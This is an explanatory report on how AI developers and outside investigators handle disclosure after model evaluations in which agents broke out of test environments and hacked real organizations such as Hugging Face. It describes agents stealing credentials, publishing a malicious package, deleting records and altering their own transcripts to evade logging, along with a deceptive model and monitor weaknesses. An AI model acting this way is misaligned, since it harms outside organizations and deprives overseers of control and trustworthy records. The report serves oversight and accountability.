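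*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their contact with the company's engineers and limited who could read their conclusions. Sometimes the lawyers preferred to have no written report.

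Google's engineers list corrective actions after an outage and circulate them widely, which is almost the reverse of the lawyers' approach and would make it harder to claim privilege. The lawyers' caution is understandable, because in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing over a data breach. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of litigation.

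Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts. An evaluation produces transcripts whether or not a lawyer is involved, so someone suing a developer could probably obtain them. It is easier to protect the investigators' analysis, including their view of the cause and their advice on how to fix it. Unfortunately, other developers would learn the most from that analysis.

Readers cannot tell how much lawyers influenced the 2026 reports. A developer could clear this up in two sentences by stating whether lawyers directed the investigation and whether the investigators were free to recommend changes.

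Schwarcz and colleagues propose that confidentiality should not depend on a lawyer's involvement, so that companies could let engineers write openly without losing protection. In exchange, companies would have stricter duties to disclose evidence about the causes of an attack. The AI Incident Reporting Act offers this protection but does not require public disclosure.

### Two models for a public investigator

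Congress has already tried to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Senator Hawley sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. Altman declined an invitation to a hearing on 30 September, for which METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but it has few technical staff, and its members want to pass laws and win elections as well as find out what happened. Hawley used part of the hearing to argue that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

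Two other U.S. public investigators are more relevant to AI. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. From 2022 until early 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) examined major cyberattacks.

| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Members | Five, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with at most three from one party | Up to 20 officials and private-sector experts within the Department of Homeland Security |
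| Power to demand evidence | Subpoenas | None |
| Reports in court | Barred from lawsuits for damages, though the investigators' factual findings can be used | No special rule |
| Status | In operation since 1967 | Members dismissed in January 2025 |

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but does not decide who should pay. Its conclusions can't be used in damages suits, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but victims can still use the facts. The airline and the manufacturer lend engineers to the fact-finding, where lawyers and insurers may not represent them, and the board does the analysis alone. This gives the board access to the companies' expertise without letting them write the report. A developer could take part in an AI investigation on the same terms.

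The CSRB had to rely on cooperation, but it could still criticize companies. In 2024, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its email service by hackers linked to China. Microsoft had published a likely cause that it could not support, and corrected the statement only after the board repeatedly asked whether it planned to. Such outside pressure is useful when a developer has explained an incident too confidently.

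The Cyber Safety Review Board's weakness was its lack of independence. Some of its members worked for technology companies with an interest in the industry it was reviewing. The government could also dismiss them at will, and did so while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board is better protected because it exists by statute, but President Trump still removed its vice chair in May 2025.

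### A federal investigator for AI incidents

Arnold and Llerena proposed an AI counterpart to the NTSB in September. According to Common Dreams, this body would be able to compel companies to hand over documents and testify, employ people able to examine the systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

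They would also limit its powers. An investigation would begin only after a clear trigger and would cover only the incident in question. The law could protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a developer did not face several investigations at once. This matters in practice because several state attorneys general have shown interest in the Hugging Face case.

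A federal investigator could have answered the questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR investigation, including what staff knew in June and how training contributed. It also would not have had to worry about whether OpenAI would invite it back. For the most serious incidents, that makes it a better lead author than the developer or a nonprofit.

The government may lack the expertise to write the report. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), most knowledge of frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The NTSB faces a similar difficulty with aircraft, and borrowing engineers has worked there. Expertise outside the AI companies is also growing. METR alone raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate incidents.

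Others would rather license private firms to examine AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, also an opinion piece, supports a bill that would have such firms monitor risks continuously and report to a federal AI center at least twice a year. It argues that the government can't simply run the tests itself because nobody has yet worked out which tests would prove a system safe. This argument is reasonable for testing models before release, but less convincing for investigations, which start from a past event that left records. A firm that had recently approved a model would also be a poor choice to explain why the model attacked somebody.

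A better objection is that investigations can be slow. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about a month, but its final reports often take one to two years. By then a developer would have replaced the model several times. Some causes would still be worth knowing, because impossible tasks and poor isolation can affect any model, but others might no longer apply. An investigator of AI incidents would need to publish the basic facts early, before it had settled every question about the cause.

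Investigators also need the evidence to be intact when they arrive. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring developers to preserve forensic records, though DW notes that the act would still depend on private companies cooperating. Developers reasonably worry that a government office holding transcripts, training details and perhaps a copy of a dangerous model would be an attractive target for spies. Letting investigators work on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, would reduce that risk.

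A federal body could investigate only a few incidents a year in depth. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious choice, unlike Kimi K3's look at a public website. The developer would still be the main author of reports on most failed evaluations, so it is important to settle the terms for outside investigators before the next incident, while nobody knows whom their findings will embarrass.

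## What to publish and what to withhold

An incident report has to leave some things out. The transcript of a hacking run can contain a working attack, someone else's password and clues to how the developer trained its model. Companies often cite security for all such omissions, but the reasons differ and stop applying at different times.

### Reasons for withholding

An unpatched flaw is the simplest case for withholding details. Until the supplier releases a patch (an update that repairs the flaw), a detailed report helps attackers, while defenders can do little about the flaw. Once customers have had time to install the patch, this reason to withhold details no longer applies.

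An attack method can stay dangerous after its first target has repaired its systems, because it may work on other targets. OpenAI's agents exploited software made by JFrog, whose *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing behind the episode at 3 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models). Few criminals could afford a search on that scale, but copying a published method would cost almost nothing. Incident reports should therefore describe what a method achieved and leave out the steps. Defenders who need the steps can get them privately. Anthropic, for example, gave technical traces of the Mythos 5 attack to the staff of PyPI, the registry where the model had published its malicious package.

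An affected organization may not want its name in a report, since other attackers might try the same weakness. The developer can ask for permission and use a pseudonym in the meantime. Passwords and customers' data should stay out even if the organization agrees to the rest.

Trade secrets have no natural end date. OpenAI had Greenblatt and the METR researchers remove exact transcript lengths and even part of a name one agent had given itself. A rough figure is often just as useful to readers. The investigators could still write that many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

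Test material loses its value when models can study it. OpenAI's agents had read the public ExploitGym paper, wrongly concluded from it that a grader would check their methods, and spent days planning around that check. So even a description of the grading can change the behavior a test is supposed to measure. Developers can solve this by replacing a test before they publish it. OpenAI took ExploitGym off its list of evaluations on 20 July, so it is hard to see why its technical report five weeks later still left out the prompt.

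### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have an established procedure for unpatched flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The supplier confirms the flaw and works out which versions of its product have it.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the finder sets a deadline.
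4. The supplier writes a patch, and the finder often tests it.
5. The supplier releases the patch with an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and tells customers what to do.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes after a further delay so that customers can update.

A disclosure deadline stops a supplier from postponing a repair forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the supplier meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and suppliers, normally publishes after 45 days.

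Many cases move faster than that. In a typical timeline that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list, GitHub's Security Lab reported flaws in 7-Zip, a file-compression program, on 21 April 2026. The fixed version came out six days later, and the lab published its findings on 22 May.

OpenAI and JFrog followed roughly the same steps. The product was Artifactory, the shared service through which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages.

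| Date in 2026 | Step | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the first flaw to JFrog | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first notice | The type of product |
| 27 July | JFrog announces a fix and lists 13 flaws | The product's name and which versions to replace |
| 28 July | OpenAI updates its notice | OpenAI's confirmation that the product was Artifactory |
| 12 August | JFrog lists 25 more flaws | Among others, a flaw that agents had used inside OpenAI's network |
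| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | How the agents had used the flaws |

OpenAI did not name Artifactory in its first notice, but it described the type of software in enough detail to narrow down the possible products. Fortune pointed out that Hugging Face did not name Artifactory in its own account either. OpenAI named the product within a day of the fix becoming public. It also helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and check the patches.

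JFrog's timing was good by the usual standards but less so by its own. It wrote that a supplier who takes weeks to act on a flaw found by a model is handing attackers "a gift". One entry in its 27 July list closely matches the flaw that OpenAI had reported three weeks earlier, on 6 July. JFrog may have given customers the repaired version before it listed the flaw. But a short deadline makes sense for any flaw a model has found, because another company's model, or a criminal's, may be able to find it too.

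JFrog also wrote that OpenAI was running fully patched software less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the compromise OpenAI discovered on 5 July, the patches did not contain the agents for long. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, since a quick patch closes only the flaws that somebody has reported.

Little information about these flaws is public. JFrog published 43 advisories between 27 July and 28 August, compared with 20 in the previous four and a half years. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found OpenAI researchers credited in at least three of the July advisories, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, the official record of another, also names someone from OpenAI as the finder. At that point neither company had confirmed which flaws the agents had used. A customer facing 13 flaws would have wanted to know which ones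 had already worked in a real attack.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, made a similar complaint about a test by the security firm Trail of Bits. An OpenAI model broke out of a widely used type of sandbox three times, the last time using three previously unknown flaws. According to the newsletter, the disclosure record for these escapes was a single line. Other developers who rely on the same sandbox software would need considerably more detail.

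### Does publication help attackers?

The argument for deadlines assumes that publicity makes suppliers work faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosing a flaw publicly made the supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

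As a hypothetical example, if a supplier has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, customers wait 100 days on average, and at 2.5% they wait 40. The researchers could not assign disclosure at random, so some of the difference they observed may come from the kinds of flaws that became public early.

Attackers read these announcements too. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham used security alerts from 960 companies to compare flaws that were immediately published in full with flaws that were disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the companies, though the total number of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. That is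 a reason to worry about days like 12 August, when JFrog listed 25 flaws.

A patch can also help attackers find a flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers. They found that when a supplier patched a previously unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

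In a recent example, JFrog released a patch for a critical flaw in Artifactory on 28 August. The security firm watchTowr saw the first attacks three to four days later, though only a small number, according to Forkast. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that the American cybersecurity agency had added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities by 2 September. JFrog says the flaw was unrelated to the OpenAI incident. The publicity may still have drawn attackers to the product, but one case can't show that.

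These studies apply directly to the flaws that agents exploit in other companies' software. They support telling the supplier first, setting a deadline and withholding the details until customers can protect themselves. Their data come from the 2000s, when people did most of the work of turning a patch into an attack. AI has probably made that work faster, so a long delay in installing a patch is riskier now.

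The studies are a much weaker guide to publishing what a model did and why. Readers of a transcript can't patch a model's recklessness, and attackers usually can't use it to break into anything. In ordinary disclosure, an outsider puts pressure on the supplier by setting a deadline, but a developer that discovers misconduct by its own model is both finder and supplier, so there is no outsider to set one. This research therefore gives little support to companies that withhold a model's reasoning on security grounds.

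### What Anthropic and OpenAI left out

Anthropic did not name the three organizations in its July post, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, and later did. It said it could not yet release other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organizations.

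That reason is convincing for the attack by Opus 4.7, because the fictional target shared its name with the real victim, so Anthropic would have to disguise even the made-up parts of the exercise. The reason becomes less convincing as time passes. Anthropic said it would work to make the other transcripts available once it could, but gave no date or conditions. It could have promised to ask each organization again after the repairs.

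Withholding names can also leave people unable to protect themselves. The July post named PyPI but not the malicious package, so the owners of the 15 systems that had run the package could not have told from the post that they were affected. Publishing the package's name would have helped attackers very little, since PyPI had already removed it.

OpenAI's technical report is inconsistent about naming companies. It names the cloud company Modal and quotes Modal's assurance that its platform was not compromised, but calls another company "Organization 1". Perhaps Modal agreed to be named and the other company refused. OpenAI could have explained the difference in one sentence, but the report doesn't include an explanation.

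OpenAI was more open about its agents' actions than about their reasoning. It published a long and quite specific account of how the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems. But it limited Greenblatt and the METR researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, although their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason.

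The agents' reasoning would be less useful to an attacker than the technical account, but more useful to someone trying to understand why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognized as unethical. OpenAI's choices therefore make more sense as a way to protect trade secrets than as a way to prevent copycats, and to its credit that is the reason it gave. A chain of thought can reveal something about how a company trains its models, and competitors do train on one another's outputs. But a hundred short quotations are far too few to train a rival model, and OpenAI could have removed any that revealed a technique.

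The investigators dealt well with the passages they could not quote. They paraphrased them in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of, so readers can see which words came from the model. Readers still lose the exact wording, which matters when judging whether an agent hesitated.

### METR's redaction statement

OpenAI had the right to remove anything not already public from the investigators' report. For each cut, the investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. The investigators also state at the start of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", which assures readers that no important cut went unmentioned.

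This works somewhat like an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators mention it, they could not honestly have made the statement. Readers would then have known that something was being withheld, without learning what it was. The statement is easy to copy because it is one sentence long and reveals nothing confidential.

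A statement of this kind is informative only if some reports carry a less favorable one. METR used nearly identical wording in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, but it also disclosed that Anthropic had cut important evidence from its later assessment of AI's effect on the company's research. METR is evidently willing to say when redactions matter.

The sentence covers only information important to the investigators' own conclusions, which were limited to seven agreed questions. OpenAI removed some context on how it had trained and used the research model. That context may not have affected any of the seven answers, but it could matter a great deal to someone asking how the behavior arose. The sentence also can't cover records that the investigators never saw.

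METR used a fuller method for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers read the unredacted text and checked all five redactions. For each one, they considered what kind of information was missing, whether they agreed with the stated reason, whether the cut balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any of their disagreements with Anthropic. They accepted all five, but thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside and that another redaction needed a more accurate label. In an earlier review, METR (2025) had also found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, and had found them correctly marked.

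Even a short list of what a report leaves out can help, because readers then know what to ask for. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed three things missing from the published version: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

The best arrangement would combine the opening sentence with a count of the redactions and a reason for each. Both sides should agree on it before the work starts, and the company should have no power to remove or reword the sentence. METR had a weaker position when it reviewed OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss, a downloadable model, because a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval for the whole post (METR, 2025). The opening sentence is useful only if the person who signs it has read the full report and doesn't work for the developer.

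### What to release, and when

The table applies these reasons to the information that a report on a failed evaluation might contain.

| Information | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dates, the model and the kind of harm | Publish at once | People can check their own systems, and attackers gain nothing they can use |
| The prompt and the list of disabled safeguards | Publish at once, unless they reveal a test still in use | Readers need them to judge whether the model broke its instructions |
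| The flawed product and its affected versions | Publish after a fix, or when the deadline passes | An earlier announcement tells attackers where to look |
| The affected organization's name | Publish after a fix and with its consent | It bears the risk of further attacks |
| The model's reasoning at the main decisions | Publish after a fix, without names or attack steps | It is often the best evidence of why the model acted |
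| Working steps for an attack or for tampering with logs | Share only with regulators, suppliers and other developers | Defenders can test their own systems, but so could attackers |
| Training details that bear on the cause | Share only with regulators or outside investigators, and publish a general description | Competitors could copy them, but someone should check the developer's explanation |
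| Unused test tasks and their answers | Withhold until the test is retired | Models that have seen them would get inflated scores |
| Passwords and personal data | Withhold permanently | Publication would harm people who had no part in the test |

Whether to name the affected organization is the hardest of these decisions. Anthropic, for example, has not named the company where Opus 4.7 downloaded user data and deleted records. The company's customers have a stronger claim to know than the general public does. The company should tell them itself, and the developer should give it the evidence to do so. If the company refuses, the developer can report the matter to the authorities without publishing the name.

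Greenblatt's report goes further than the table in one respect, explaining in some detail how agents altered parts of their own transcripts. Other developers needed a warning, and no obvious private channel would have reached them all. But future models may learn from the public text. On 6 October, METR itself argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security. By that logic, full instructions for defeating such a tool belong in a restricted version of the report. State regulators could hold that version, since the reports they receive are already confidential.

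### Security or reputation

Skeptics can reasonably suspect that companies cite security to withhold information that would embarrass them. OpenAI's first notice left out the warnings its staff had seen in May and June. Publishing them would not have helped an attacker, and no supplier had to patch anything first. According to the technical report, OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, which may keep some of their analysis confidential for reasons unrelated to safety.

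However, publishing early is risky, as the attacks on Artifactory within days of a patch show. Organizations also publish things that don't help their reputations. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems, although it believed that the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. In the same post, it reported that a first scan of its evaluations had found no agents hacking outsiders, and promised a more detailed update.

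Timing helps to tell the two motives apart. A company that withholds something for security should be willing to publish it once the danger has passed. OpenAI did this with Artifactory, which it named the day after JFrog announced the fix. But it withheld the early warnings for another five weeks without a security reason, and its handling of the prompt doesn't meet this standard either.

A developer could make its redactions easy to check by marking each one with a reason and a date for reconsidering it. A dishonest company could still give an acceptable-sounding reason for withholding an embarrassing fact. But it would then have to defend that reason again on the date it had set, and an outside reviewer who had seen the unredacted report could contradict it.

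## What the reports have changed

OpenAI's notice of 21 July led at least one other company to check its own records. Anthropic began searching its evaluation records two days after the notice. It wrote that it did so "in response to this incident", and said so again in a follow-up post a month later. Few effects of an incident report are this easy to trace. Much else changed at AI companies after July, but some of those changes had other causes, and some were under way before any agent reached Hugging Face.

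### The chain of disclosures

OpenAI probably learned of its second incident because its report on the first prompted Anthropic's search. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular that Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm worked on the problem with a customer, disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. Irregular doesn't name the customer, but the dates suggest it was Anthropic. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website.

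The table sets out what is known about the other events of the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to an earlier report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Xbow, a security company, discloses an old incident | Probable, from the timing and the resemblance |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its search | Anthropic states it |
| 28 July | AISI discovers its agents' attacks | None, since its own security monitoring raised the alarm |
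| 29 July | Irregular informs OpenAI | Probable, by way of Anthropic |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | Probable for the discovery, but the press had the story |
| August | Frontier Security reports on Kimi K3 | Sequence only |
| 31 August | METR reports a scan of its own evaluations | Likely but unstated |

Xbow sells AI agents that look for security holes in clients' systems, with the clients' permission. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the company forgot to switch on its safeguards for a laboratory test. Its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's internal messaging and cloud accounts. Xbow kept this to itself for seven months, then talked about it the day after OpenAI's notice. A company may find it much easier to mention an embarrassing incident once a larger company has admitted something worse.

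Earlier incident reports may have made it easier for Meta to admit its breach, but they also let it say very little, because readers could fill in the rest from what Anthropic had written. Meta did not announce the incident. Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter. A Meta spokesperson then confirmed it in a statement that compared the breach to those other companies had already reported, which Willison (2026) quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

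The Next Web (2026) called Meta's disclosure the third such admission from a major laboratory in three weeks. The count of companies is correct, but it overstates the number of separate discoveries. Irregular writes that all its customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue, and that it held back its own account until they had commented. It also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which does not match Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular's post deals mainly with the scenario in which the fictional target had a real namesake, and gives little information about the other two.

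OpenAI's notice apparently made no difference to AISI, which is evidence against a strong effect. AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, according to OpenAI. That was four days after the notice and two days after Anthropic had responded to it by stopping all its cyber evaluations. The notice may not have looked relevant to AISI, because it described an escape from a closed environment and AISI's was deliberately open. AISI later admitted that it had not revisited its view of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

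Two METR staff had spent six days at OpenAI reading about agents that hacked outsiders by the time METR published the result of its scan. The incident probably had something to do with the scan, but METR doesn't say. Frontier Security compared Kimi K3's behavior with the American cases, but nothing suggests that it ran its evaluation because of them. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* attributes the disclosure to Frontier alone, and the developer, Moonshot, did not make it.

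Google has made no known disclosure of this kind. It may have searched its records and found nothing, or it may not have searched. METR's one sentence about finding no evidence is more useful than silence because readers know that somebody looked.

### OpenAI's promises

A report can also change the company that writes it. OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan of action, and OpenAI made further promises in other posts. The table lists the main commitments.

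| Promise | Date or named owner | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full technical report | None | Published on 26 August |
| Isolate research workloads from the internet and from one another | None | OpenAI said in August that some controls were in place and others under way |
| Monitor models' reasoning in training and evaluations that use tools | None | OpenAI made this a requirement for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level. METR's October exercise found weaknesses in its internal monitoring |
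| Notify staff within 30 minutes of a flagged event | None | Alerts were running in August, but OpenAI gave no figures on their speed |
| Pause activity if responders can't dismiss an urgent alert within 30 minutes | Whoever is on call | OpenAI described this as current practice in August |
| Stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds | None | In development in August |
| Set triggers for escalation and decide who can restart a run | None | In development in August |
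| Train models to stop safely when a task is broken | None | Under way in August |
| Review outside testing and convene other laboratories and institutes | "In the coming weeks", from 4 August | None known |

Nearly all the evidence in the last column comes from OpenAI, and most of it dates from the same day as the promises. OpenAI introduces its lists of measures with the words "Changes made", but many entries describe tools it "is developing" or controls it "is narrowing", so someone skimming the report could mistake plans for completed changes.

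OpenAI's most specific commitments are the two half-hour limits. The target is for the monitoring system to notify security and research staff within half an hour of flagging something. Those staff can then investigate an urgent alert for up to half an hour before they have to pause the activity. If OpenAI meets both limits, no more than an hour should pass between the flag and the pause.

On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Under the new limits, they would have paused them within an hour of the alert, before agents stole the credentials that opened OpenAI's stored secrets, if the alert had counted as urgent. It might not have, because it concerned unusual account activity, which is vaguer than a clear breach of a security boundary, and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August.

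OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the test behind it is weak. OpenAI says it improved the monitor's ability to catch this type of behavior "using the hindsight of our investigation", so the monitor should recognize this incident. OpenAI also does not say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged, and a monitor that flagged everything would have caught the agents in time too.

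False alarms are a particular problem in hacking tests. Irregular points out that most tools flag a model's permitted attacks on its simulated target, so staff have to find the one real attack among thousands of false alarms. The October exercise by METR and Redwood is better evidence than the claim about July, because outsiders chose what to try.

OpenAI's most disruptive responses were delays. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release. Some of that work had resumed by late August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model did not meet OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its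 authorized tasks. Both problems had also appeared in the Hugging Face incident.

Shelving a product is stronger evidence of a change than planning new controls, because it costs money and is hard to fake. It is less clear that the incident caused OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, OpenAI gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards, the incident and "separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". A more capable model might have led to stricter standards even without the Hugging Face break-in, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the model under its June standards.

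### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic made fewer promises in its first post, but it returned to them publicly 32 days later.

| Promise of 30 July | Date or named owner | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack | Within a week | Released |
| Have METR review the incidents | None | Terms announced in September, with no report in METR's list on 23 November |
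| Monitor evaluations continuously | None | By 31 August, a real-time system could block an action, end the task and alert a person |
| Check outside testing firms more rigorously | None | By 31 August, Anthropic had asked them to commit to a set of practices |
| Train models against going to such lengths | None | Newer models behaved better in simulations, but they recognized the simulations |

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. Both had resumed by the end of August, with new precautions. It also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but certain environments remained paused pending human review or a better monitor.

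During the pause, Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach something outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Companies seldom disclose near misses like these, and Anthropic might not have looked for them without the July incidents. The disclosure would have been even more useful if it had said how many there were.

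The follow-up post also shows how easily readers can credit a report with changes it didn't cause. Anthropic writes that it moved 150 product engineers to security work in April, when it was worried about attackers stealing its models, and that most of the teams had met their goals by early summer. The engineers had largely finished before Anthropic knew about any of the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless presents the transfer as part of the company's response.

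Changes to Anthropic's regular assessment of its own risks are easier to connect with the reports. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that assessment, finds that cyber incidents account for more of the changes than anything else, affecting the sections on misalignment, monitoring, data retention and the protection of model weights. The blogger traces this mainly to AISI's report, which had appeared less than two weeks before. The blogger also notes that offensive hacking isn't one of the four threats for which Anthropic's safety policy sets formal thresholds, so the incidents had not yet changed the rules for how the company must respond.

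Both developers could make their progress much easier to follow. METR wrote about the attacks on its own systems only after it had finished most of the repairs, and it gave the date on which its list was accurate. It had hired a head of security, shut down old systems and separated its public services from its internal ones. In 2017, GitLab linked its promised fixes to public tickets. A developer that can't reveal the details of its security could still publish a list that marks each action as planned, under way or finished, and update it every few months.

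### Toward common rules for testing

Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow the most detailed set of rules to come out of the summer. The rules apply to any organization that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved, state which systems and actions are in scope, and monitor the run closely enough to end it if the model goes outside that scope.

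One rule from Anthropic is to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. Its own prompts had included that false claim. An instruction would have remained valid even with the connection open.

AISI arrived at several of the same rules after its own incident. It will require staff to justify internet access in its cyber ranges, add live monitoring and check that the intended solution to a task works. Irregular plans to check again before each run whether a fictional company name matches a real one, since people keep registering new domains. Its check when designing the evaluation missed the real domain because the domain was obscure.

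This agreement is encouraging, and it probably comes partly from the organizations reading one another's reports. Anthropic says it learned from OpenAI's disclosure that it should strengthen the sandbox itself, although Anthropic's own models had simply used an open connection. Each organization could equally have drawn the other rules from its own mistakes, because the mistakes were so similar.

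Irregular and Anthropic still disagree about how much internet access a test needs. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what a criminal could do with the model. Anthropic allows internet access as an exception, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. That seems a sensible compromise, but it depends on monitoring that Irregular considers immature.

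These are separate sets of rules, and a testing firm with several clients may have to follow all of them. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practices. OpenAI said it would contribute to the paper and promised to bring developers, testers and national institutes together. Neither effort has produced a known joint standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is an obvious place to agree on one.

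On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the lawmakers who wrote their states' AI safety laws, called on the leading companies to adopt a broader agreement, the Mutually Agreed Pacing framework. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the companies would negotiate it jointly and outside parties would verify it. The lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in as a warning and said the framework should not replace legislation.

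The lawmakers' proposal concerns how fast companies develop AI, so it would not by itself make tests safer or reports more complete. Four days earlier, Anthropic had written that it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible. The lawmakers therefore probably did not change Anthropic's position, but both could clearly cite the incidents in support of their views.

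### What disclosure cost the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic attracted much more official attention after publishing their incident reports. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

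In Europe, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

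*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still considering answers from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the decision could slip into January, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The companies have a serious defense, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to this kind of testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

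After reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into a customer's system at Modal, the consumer group Public Citizen called for immediate hearings and urged Congress to obtain the incident reports. It argued that "voluntary disclosures after the fact" could not replace oversight. Senator Hawley's inquiry and the Senate hearing followed in September.

Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI released many of the details a month later.

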